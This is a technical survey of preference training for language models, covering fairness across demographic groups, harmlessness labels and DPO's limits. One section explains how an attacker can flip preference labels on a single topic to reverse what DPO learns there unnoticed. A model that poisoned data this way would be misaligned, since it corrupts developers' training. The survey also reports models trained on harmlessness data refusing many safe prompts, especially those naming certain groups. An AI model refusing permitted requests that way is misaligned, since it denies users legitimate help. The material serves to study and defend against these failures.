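Even a weak preference can have a large effect when a policy trains against it for many steps. To minimise bias, Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on conversations that didn't refer to any person. They then trained it with GRPO on the invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, using the Skywork reward.

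The policy's answers earned more reward but became less equal. On DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, ordinary GRPO ended with a larger gap between groups than any alternative the researchers tried. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions where the right answer is to treat two groups equally. After training, three language models judging the open-ended answers gave lower scores than before on all four criteria: substance, assumed ability, tone, and avoiding unsolicited remarks about the user's group.

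The multiple-choice BBQ test didn't detect the problem. The trained model scored as less biased than the starting model, so a developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that training had helped.

The judges' scores are only indirect evidence of unequal treatment. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the same prompt with the attribute changed. A judge who saw only the tips about plumbers might not guess that a man would have received a repair guide. The judges also agreed with each other only modestly after correcting for chance (0.26, where 1 is perfect).

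### Four ways to connect the two prompts

GRPO never compares the answers to the two versions of a prompt, so the researchers tried four ways to add a comparison. Three use the reward model, and two of those also use a program that swaps demographic words in an answer, for example by changing "she" to "he".

| Method | What it adds to GRPO | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | A penalty when the two prompts lead to different next-token probabilities | Short group-specific phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
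| Reward symmetrisation | The average of an answer's reward under its own prompt and its swapped version's reward under the other prompt | Whole paragraphs about the user's group |
| Reward expectation matching | A penalty when the average rewards for the two prompts differ | Group-specific framing and changes of substance |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | The same kind of penalty, but with both sets of answers scored under the same prompt | Mostly unsolicited comments and disclaimers |

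Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model listed tasks such as managing risk and measuring performance. For a female executive, the list included "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". Small differences in the probability of each token can add up to a very different answer.

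Reward symmetrisation doesn't penalise unequal rewards directly. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

Reward expectation matching penalises a difference in average reward, but it compares rewards from different prompts, which have no common zero. Suppose both users receive the same answers, and the reward model adds 0.24 to every reward under the man's prompt. The method would penalise this offset as if the answers differed, pushing the man's average reward down and the woman's up.

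The transformed version solves this problem. Let x be the woman's prompt and y an answer to it, x′ the man's prompt and y′ an answer to that, and τ the program that swaps demographic words. The method minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Both rewards in the first term use the woman's prompt, so a constant added to every reward for that prompt cancels out. In the tap example, the first term compares the tips about plumbers with the repair guide as answers to the woman. If the reward model scores the guide higher, the penalty is positive. Training can reduce the penalty by improving the woman's answers or by making the man's worse, though the ordinary GRPO reward discourages making them worse.

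This method received the highest scores from the judges. On prompts that mentioned no demographic group, its answers earned about as much reward as those from ordinary GRPO, so general quality suffered little. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none restored the starting model's invariance, and reward expectation matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. The starting model is a demanding standard because it was also unhelpful, and a model can treat people equally by giving everyone poor answers.

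The researchers also trained on a mixture of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts without demographic information, applying the transformed method only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent pairs stayed close to the starting model's, but fell with ordinary GRPO. However, the final DiscrimEval gap was as large as with ordinary GRPO, and the model did worse on multiple-choice questions that required treating groups differently. The method therefore helped the model distinguish the two kinds of prompt in open-ended answers, but not in forced choices.

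### Reinforcement learning can also narrow the gap

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite effect in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's researchers generated answers to the same real prompts for users with different stored names. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as by advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. In tests of four models, these biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. The final models' net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random prompts. The researchers also found no significant difference in GPT-4o mini's answer quality by gender or race.

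Both results can be right. OpenAI's models had clear biases before reinforcement learning, so training had more bias to remove, while Demir and colleagues deliberately started with as little bias as possible. A stored first name is also a weaker cue than the words "I'm a woman". Eloundou and colleagues' result shows that the gap doesn't have to widen, but they measured the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show that pairwise labels caused the improvement.

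### When the answer mentions the group

Reward models can also react to a group that the answer mentions. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) adds sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise identical answers and calls the resulting change in preference *prefix bias*.

The main example is a Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes serving as preferences. It preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. These rates show only that the preference was consistent, but a second test shows that it was also strong enough to change rankings. The reward model normally picked the better of two different answers 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer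 began with "I am a woman."

The direction of the bias depended on the data. Reward models trained on Reddit data preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." and generally preferred "I am black." to "I am white." Those trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers preferred answers with no such sentence, and tended to favour "white" over "black". The base models differed before preference training, but training on the Reddit data gave them similar preferences, which is good evidence that the bias came mainly from the data.

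Ordinary labels can correct much of this bias, because both answers respond to the same prompt. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair, added random identity sentences to the answers, and kept the original label. The reward model then learned that these sentences don't predict which answer wins. The sentences affected its accuracy substantially less after this training, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell only a little. Training on sentences about race also reduced the effect of sentences about gender, though less than training on sentences about gender did.

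The correction relies on the researchers' decision that the sentences should not affect the label. That decision is reasonable for most legal questions, but an answer about recovering from childbirth may be more credible if the writer has experienced it. The test also changes who appears to be giving the advice, not who is asking for it, so a reward model without prefix bias could still favour tips about plumbers when the user is a woman.

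### Comparing average rewards between groups

Matched prompts can't capture every kind of unequal treatment, because people from different groups often ask different questions. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure fairness without matching the prompts. They treated eight academic disciplines as social groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts per discipline from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. Each prompt was a request for an abstract to go with a title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They assumed the abstracts were equally good in every discipline, so a fair reward model should give each discipline's abstracts the same average score.

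For each of the eight reward models tested, the differences between disciplines were statistically significant in at least 23 of the 28 pairs.

These differences are weak evidence of unfairness because they come from comparing rewards across prompts. A higher average reward for physics matters only if developers use raw scores to choose between prompts, for example when they filter training data.

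Another problem is that the benchmark's main measure of size divides the largest difference between disciplines by the average reward, which has no fixed zero. Suppose two disciplines average 1 and 2, a difference of 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the rankings unchanged but reduce the figure to 9%. Song and colleagues use this measure to conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, but that result may only reflect where each model's scores are centred.

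A reward model's agreement with people's choices doesn't have this problem, since each choice compares answers to the same prompt. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They examined how well the models agreed with each group's choices and how the models scored answers associated with each group, and found significant differences between groups.

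### Adding group constraints to the pairwise loss

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add the group to each label and constrain the reward model during training. The group can describe the user or a person in the prompt. For each group i, let q_i be the average probability that the reward model gives to the choices recorded in that group's labels:

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) \mid \text{group } i\big]$$

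The method, FARO, minimises the ordinary pairwise loss while keeping these averages close together. It compares every group with a reference group, group 1, and allows a difference of up to γ_i:

$$\min_r \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(r) + \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i\big(|q_1 - q_i| - \gamma_i\big)$$

Here L is the pairwise loss and λ_i is a penalty weight that grows while group i's difference exceeds the limit. Suppose the reward model gives an average probability of 80% to men's choices and 65% to women's. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the penalty pushes the two averages closer together. Either better predictions of women's choices or worse predictions of men's can reduce the difference. For DPO, the same constraint applies to the implicit rewards.

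The constraint equalises how confidently the reward model predicts each group's labels, but not the quality of the answers each group receives. Suppose the rewards in the tap example equal the usefulness ratings. The difference in reward between the two answers is then 3 for both users, so the reward model gives each user's choice a probability of 95%. This satisfies the constraint exactly, even though the woman still gets the tips about plumbers.

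Choi and colleagues call this version demographic parity. They also offer a version they call counterfactual fairness, which requires equal averages among people who share another attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age. This is demographic parity within each age group. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness instead uses a causal model to compare a person's outcome with what it would have been if the same person had belonged to another group. Silva showed that equal averages don't guarantee that these two outcomes match.

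The paper also offers a proof that a fairer reward leads to a fairer policy, but the proof assumes that a smaller disparity in predicted preferences produces a smaller disparity in the policy. This isn't true in general. In the tap example, there is no disparity in predicted preferences but a large one in the advice.

In experiments with three small language models, FARO reduced bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions. For Gemma 2 2B, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with the parity constraint and to 10.6 with the conditional version, while accuracy changed by about one point or less. However, the researchers compared FARO with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same labels without constraints, so ordinary preference training might have produced some of the improvement.

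### Building a pair from two users' answers

Binary labels can teach equal treatment if developers build pairs from the answers to both users. They could take the repair guide written for the man, change any references to him, and pair it with the tips about plumbers as a second answer to the woman. An annotator who chose the guide would supply the comparison missing from the original data. A tie would suggest that the two users were getting equally good advice. The transformed method makes the same comparison with a reward model instead of an annotator.

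Such pairs require matched prompts and a decision that the attribute shouldn't matter. Without that decision, swapping the words that name the attribute could teach the model to answer a request for female filmmakers with a list of men. If developers have only the users' group attributes, they can check whether a reward model predicts one group's choices less well than another's, even when the groups ask different questions, but they can't tell which users should receive the same answer.

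Comparing answers by quality can also miss differences in content. An annotator might consider advice to become a doctor and advice to become a nurse equally good for Mary, and record a tie. Training on that label would not discourage a model from recommending medicine to John and nursing to Mary. To prevent this, someone has to judge whether the two answers are equivalent, not just equally good.

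Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to automate a judgement of this kind, and it agreed with human raters more closely on gender than on race. For gender, its ratings of harmful stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, the correlation ranged from 0.75 in comparisons of Asian and White names to 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

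## Harm judgements on hostile prompts and labels from hostile annotators

A chatbot's answer to a dangerous request has to meet a standard, and a label that ranks two answers doesn't show whether either one meets it. This matters most for hostile prompts, which people write to make a model cause harm. A model without safety training may give two bad answers to such a prompt, and the annotator still has to mark one as better.

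### Choosing the more harmful answer

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known public dataset of this kind, which comes from Anthropic. Workers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, they asked a model for help and picked the better of its two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful answer, so the other answer counts as the preferred one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

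Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful because its researchers considered harm a complex and subjective concept (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). About 50 of the 324 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, so a small group's ideas of harm shaped most of the data. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the combined dataset themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

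The workers also recorded how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences, then gave the rest equal weight. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers to rate how harmful and how actionable the answers were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and did not report them.

Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse with every turn. This was useful for exploring bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues thought it was probably a poor way to teach a model to behave well, and advised other developers to continue from the better answer. Once a model has started complying with a harmful request, both of its next answers are likely to be harmful.

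### Why the less harmful answer may be unacceptable

Suppose a user asks how to steal parcels from the neighbours' porches, and annotators compare two pairs of answers:

| Pair | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | Vague advice about stealing parcels | A detailed plan |
| Both safe | A refusal that explains the harm | A one-line refusal |

If 88% of annotators choose the winner each time, the reward difference is 2 in both pairs. No comparison links the harmful answers to the refusals, either directly or through other answers. The labels therefore fit equally well if the harmful answers have rewards of −8 and −10 and the refusals 10 and 8, or the other way round.

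Training on the first pair alone could even make refusals rarer. Suppose the reference model gives the detailed plan 60% of the time, the vague advice 39% and a refusal 1%. The labels make the vague advice's reward 2 points higher than the plan's but leave the refusal's reward undetermined. If the reward model scores the refusal halfway between the two, the best policy at β = 1 refuses 0.8% of the time. If it scores the refusal 2 points above the vague advice, the best policy refuses 14% of the time.

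Developers can fix this by including a refusal in some of the pairs. If they consider a plain refusal acceptable, they can also judge every other answer by whether it is more harmful than the refusal.

The missing standard also affects how developers measure harm. Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its lowest score in each conversation as one measure of an attack's success. Rewards for different prompts have no common zero, so a low score could partly reflect the prompt. Assigning workers to models at random reduces this problem because each model should face a similar mix of attacks. The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings don't depend on the reward model.

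### An audit of the winning answers

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how often the winners in Anthropic's harmlessness data were acceptable. They read a random tenth of the 42,000 winning conversations and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Share of winners |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
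| Unhelpful: the model misunderstands, repeats the question or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complies or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

The workers' labels could all be correct, since a nonsensical answer is less harmful than a useful plan for a crime. The three categories depend on the researchers' judgement, and only one researcher read each conversation. But even if the share judged acceptable were far off, most winners would still be unsuitable as examples of good behaviour.

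To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models that had little or no previous safety training. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused at most 0.13% of safe prompts and 1.4% of unsafe ones. Those trained on the full dataset refused far more of both. A third version left out every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young":

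| Model | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Refusal rates varied with the identity term in the prompt. Among safe questions related to discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans, 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, and 20% of those with the word "older". Some identity terms appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model could learn to associate the terms themselves with harm. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. It also lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts, so part of the change probably came from the models becoming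 generally less cautious.

These experiments don't show how much of the behaviour came from the comparisons, because the researchers trained each model to imitate the winning answers before running DPO. Imitation treats every winner as a good answer, but the workers had only preferred it to the alternative. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted some failures to understand the question as refusals. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

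### Labelling each answer as safe or unsafe

Separate labels for helpfulness and harm avoid one source of confusion on hostile prompts, where the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, but each harmlessness comparison still recorded only which answer was more harmful, not how harmful either was.

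A safety label on each answer supplies the missing standard. Let c(x, y) be an answer's *cost*, a score for how harmful it is, and let s be +1 if annotators call the answer unsafe and −1 if they call it safe. Developers can add this term to the pairwise loss for each answer:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot c(x,y)\big)$$

The term pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. In the parcel example, the vague advice and the detailed plan would both get positive costs, and both refusals would get negative ones. Adding the same number to every cost would now change the loss, so the costs have a meaningful zero.

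Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared several ways of using separate judgements. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. One method, Safe-RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while limiting the cost. Reward Soup trains policies on separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards and averages their parameters. A simpler rule for DPO puts safety first: the more helpful answer wins if both are safe, and otherwise the less harmful one wins. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers, with higher scores being better:

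| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | Mistral 7B, helpfulness | Mistral 7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 4.90 | 8.70 |
| DPO, safe first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 4.90 | 6.31 |

The safe-first rule turns the separate judgements back into one binary label. When both answers are unsafe, the winner is still harmful, and DPO makes it more likely relative to the loser. This may explain the rule's low harmlessness scores, but the difference could also come from the other two methods' use of reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. Reward Soup did about as well on harmlessness as Safe-RLHF without a limit on cost, so the results don't show that a limit is necessary. Safe-RLHF also made Mistral much less helpful.

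### How stable are judgements of harm?

A safety label is useful only if people apply a similar standard from one answer to the next. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest possible harm). The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the scale.

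Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' measured demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and those with more education tended to give lower ones.

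Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used these ratings to argue that many annotations don't reflect any stable preference. Their headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results support a figure of 11.3%. They split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people from each, and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half, which removes the inconsistent annotators, changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts. Drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two groups together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

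Some of those 17 changes would happen with any half of the annotators. If the share of annotators calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across prompts, a randomly chosen half would reverse about 6 of the 150 verdicts. The rate of changed verdicts would probably be lower in a dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

The filter may not have removed the least reliable people. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful annotator who rates mild and severe prompts differently would look less consistent than one who rates them all the same. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter may have partly selected stricter people.

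The study's evidence on wording is more direct, but it comes from only three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The average rating differed by 15 points for the reactor prompts, but by about 1 point or less for the other two pairs. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation in a person's answers.

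The researchers found repeated ratings in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". The researchers closely examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, which shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

These data are all ratings, and the PluriHarms ratings are of prompts, not answers. Pairwise labels may be less sensitive to wording. If rewording a request makes it seem 30 points more harmful, both answers to it may seem 30 points worse, leaving their order unchanged. Such shifts are a greater problem for safety labels, because 30 points can move an answer from safe to unsafe.

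Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the questions to find annotators who contradict themselves. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeated questions would catch careless annotators, but not one who deliberately gives the same wrong answer each time.

### Flipped labels look like honest disagreement

A hostile annotator can sabotage a binary label by swapping the winner and the loser. If 88% of people prefer a refusal to a detailed plan for stealing parcels, then 12% of honest labels favour the plan, and a flipped label looks exactly like one of them. The label doesn't record who supplied it or how confident they were. A strength grade wouldn't solve this, because a hostile annotator can lie about that too. Flips can also be accidental, for example if one of Anthropic's workers forgot that the task was to pick the more harmful answer.

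DPO learns from flipped labels as readily as from correct ones. Liang and colleagues used this by training one model on the harmlessness labels and another on the same labels reversed. They then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's to find a direction that makes a model less harmful.

Flipping preference labels at random weakens the preference a model learns, but concentrating the flips on one topic can reverse the preference there. Suppose 30% of the labels in a dataset are flipped, and 88% of people prefer the better answer in every pair. If the flips are random, the better answer still gets 65% of the labels, and the fitted reward difference falls from 2 to 0.6. If all the flips fall on one topic that makes up 30% of the dataset, the better answer gets only 12% of the labels on that topic and 88% everywhere else. The model then learns the opposite preference on the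 targeted topic, while the other topics look normal.

Developers who know the rate of random errors can correct for them. If ε is the error rate and p′ is the observed share of votes, the true share is

$$p = \frac{p' - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.3, the correction turns an observed share of 65% back into the original 88%. But it worsens the effect of targeted flips, turning the 12% on the targeted topic into −45% and the 88% elsewhere into 145%. No reward difference can produce such shares, so a loss with this correction built in keeps pushing the rewards apart, in the wrong direction on the targeted topic.

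### When a few flips are not enough

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculated a minimum number of preference labels that an attacker would need to flip for DPO to produce a policy of the attacker's choice. Their theory covers *log-linear* policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and training changes only the weights on them. Training a real language model also changes the features, so the results only suggest what might happen there.

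In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. The correct label and the flipped one push in opposite directions, with strengths that always add up to β. If the model gives the winner a probability of 88%, the correct label pushes with strength 0.12β and the flipped one with 0.88β, and at 50% each pushes with 0.5β. The flip therefore changes the gradient by β times the distance between the two answers' features. That distance is at most 2 when the features have a length of at most 1, so one flip can change the total gradient by at most 2β.

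For training to settle on the attacker's policy, the flips have to cancel the push that the clean dataset would exert at that point. If the size of that push is G, then

$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{G}{2\beta}$$

For example, if the clean data push away from the attacker's policy with a total strength of 1,000β, 499 flips can't be enough. Doubling the dataset with similar labels roughly doubles G, and so roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. A few flips can't move a policy far if a large dataset consistently pushes it back. But if the attacker wants only a slight change, G is small and the bound gives little protection.

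The bound also doesn't guarantee that an attack with enough flips will work, since the available pairs may not push in the direction the attacker needs. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker needs more of them for a given G. But most of G also shrinks in proportion to β, so lowering β doesn't necessarily make training safer.

### What trimming and regularisation cost

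In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also test defences that don't require knowing which labels are wrong. They estimate how much each pair could affect training if its label were flipped. *Trimming* removes the pairs with the largest possible effect, whether or not their labels look suspicious. *Regularisation* keeps the pairs but penalises the model for moving its weights away from those of the reference model.

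They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each policy was from the one that ordinary DPO learned from clean labels, measured by KL divergence over a fixed set of candidate answers. The defender knew the true number of flips.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips towards a chosen policy |
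|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips worked best against random flips but made both kinds of targeted attack more damaging. Trimming worked very well when the flips were on the highest-impact pairs, because it removed all the flipped pairs. When the flips were towards a chosen policy, trimming did slightly worse than using no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded many correct ones.

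Regularisation more than halved the damage from the chosen-policy attack, but it also moved the policy away from the clean result when there was no attack. It protects the model partly by limiting how much it learns from all labels, including good ones. WDPO, an existing method designed for changes in the data, did better still against this attack, with a distance of 0.103. That distance stayed between 0.096 and 0.103 in all four columns, so most of it was present even without an attack.

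Trimming also distorts the policy if developers overestimate the number of flips. When Yang and colleagues trimmed 30% of a clean dataset, the policy ended up 0.018 from the clean result. Reducing the weight of those pairs instead of removing them lowered the distance to 0.007. If developers underestimate the number of flips, the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

These distances don't measure the quality or safety of the answers, so there could still be a serious failure when the distance is small. Trimming removes the pairs whose answers have the most different features. In safety data, these could include the clearest comparisons between a refusal and a dangerous answer.

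The defences are harder to justify against weaker attacks. In further tests on three datasets, the regularised versions of trimming did better than ordinary DPO when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. When fewer labels were wrong, the defences sometimes moved the policy further from the clean result than the flipped labels did.

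## When DPO cannot represent the reward behind the labels

DPO can go wrong even with unlimited labels, all given honestly. Its derivation assumes that training can change each answer's probability freely, which no real network allows. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does without that assumption.

Every setting of the policy's parameters gives one set of implicit rewards. Write 𝓡 for all the implicit rewards the policy can express in this way. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so 𝓡 leaves out most reward functions. Let p*ᵢⱼ be the true share of annotators who prefer answer i to answer j, pᵢⱼ(r) the share that a reward r predicts, and nᵢⱼ the number of times the dataset compares the two. With unlimited labels, DPO finds

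$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

If 𝓡 contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter, provided that the comparisons link all the answers. If it doesn't, DPO is misspecified, and it selects the reward in 𝓡 that fits best on average, with the most weight on the pairs that developers compared most often.

### Three answers and one parameter

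The main example in the paper has a single prompt and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Call them the good, best and poor answers. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the three answers probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each answer a third of the time and earns an average reward of 2.00.

With β = 1, the good answer's implicit reward is θ above the poor answer's, and the best answer's is θ below it. The true differences are +1 and +2, so both implicit rewards should be above the poor answer's, but no θ achieves this. Ordering the good and poor answers correctly requires a positive θ, but the other two comparisons require a negative one.

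Suppose 80% of the labels compare good with poor and 10% go to each of the other pairs. The loss is lowest when θ is about 0.3:

| Comparison | Share of labels | True win rate | Win rate predicted at θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good beats poor | 80% | 73% | 57% |
| Best beats poor | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Best beats good | 10% | 73% | 35% |

DPO fits the common comparison better by getting the other two backwards. The trained policy gives the good answer 44% of the time, the best answer 24% and the poor answer 32%. Its average reward is 0.44 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.32 × 1, or about 1.92, which is lower than before training.

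More labels in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact win rates. If developers instead compare all three pairs equally often, θ comes out at −0.43 and the average reward rises to 2.17. Training changes from helpful to harmful when comparisons of good with poor exceed about 65% of the dataset, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. In a real dataset, almost every pair of answers appears only once, so the result depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

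### What two-stage RLHF does with the same labels

A separate reward model with a free score for each answer would recover the differences between 2, 3 and 1 exactly. Any mix of comparisons that links the three answers would be enough, because the model can fit all the differences at once.

The second stage then finds the θ that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. The policy still can't raise both of the better answers above the poor one, but the trade-off now depends on reward instead of how often each pair appears. At β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0. With that θ, the policy gives the best answer 66% of the time and earns an average reward of 2.42.

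With the correct reward and exact optimisation, the RL stage of RLHF cannot lower the average reward below the reference model's. The reference model is one of the available policies and has zero KL penalty, so any policy that beats it after subtracting the penalty must have at least as high an average reward. DPO has no such guarantee, because a policy with a lower DPO loss can have a lower average reward.

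The advantage depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. If the reward model could represent only the differences that the policy can, it would fit the same compromise as DPO, and the second stage would also end at θ = 0.3.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO that gives the loss some of this flexibility without a separate reward model. *AuxDPO* adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. If d is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss on a label becomes

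$$-\log \sigma\big(d + \delta^+ - \delta^-\big)$$

Without a constraint, the offsets could fit the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the policy chosen by two-stage RLHF, at least for small steps away from the reference model. In symbols, the offsets must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

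The left side is the direction in which the offsets would move the policy if they were rewards. When it is zero, the offsets can account for the part of the true reward that cannot affect the policy.

In the three-answer example, the constraint gives the good and best answers the same offset, while the poor answer can have a different one. The offsets then cancel between good and best, so θ alone has to produce the true difference of 1 in favour of the best answer. This requires θ = −0.5. Setting the shared offset 1.5 above the poor answer's makes the other two differences correct as well. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer matter:

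| Method (β = 1) | θ | Good | Best | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 80% of labels on good and poor | 0.3 | 44% | 24% | 32% | 1.92 |
| DPO, equal numbers of labels | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In a simulation with 50 comparisons of good with poor and 5 of each other pair, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an average reward of 1.90, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 2.20.

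They also trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP adds a penalty for lowering the preferred response's probability.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
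| UltraFeedback (general preferences) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

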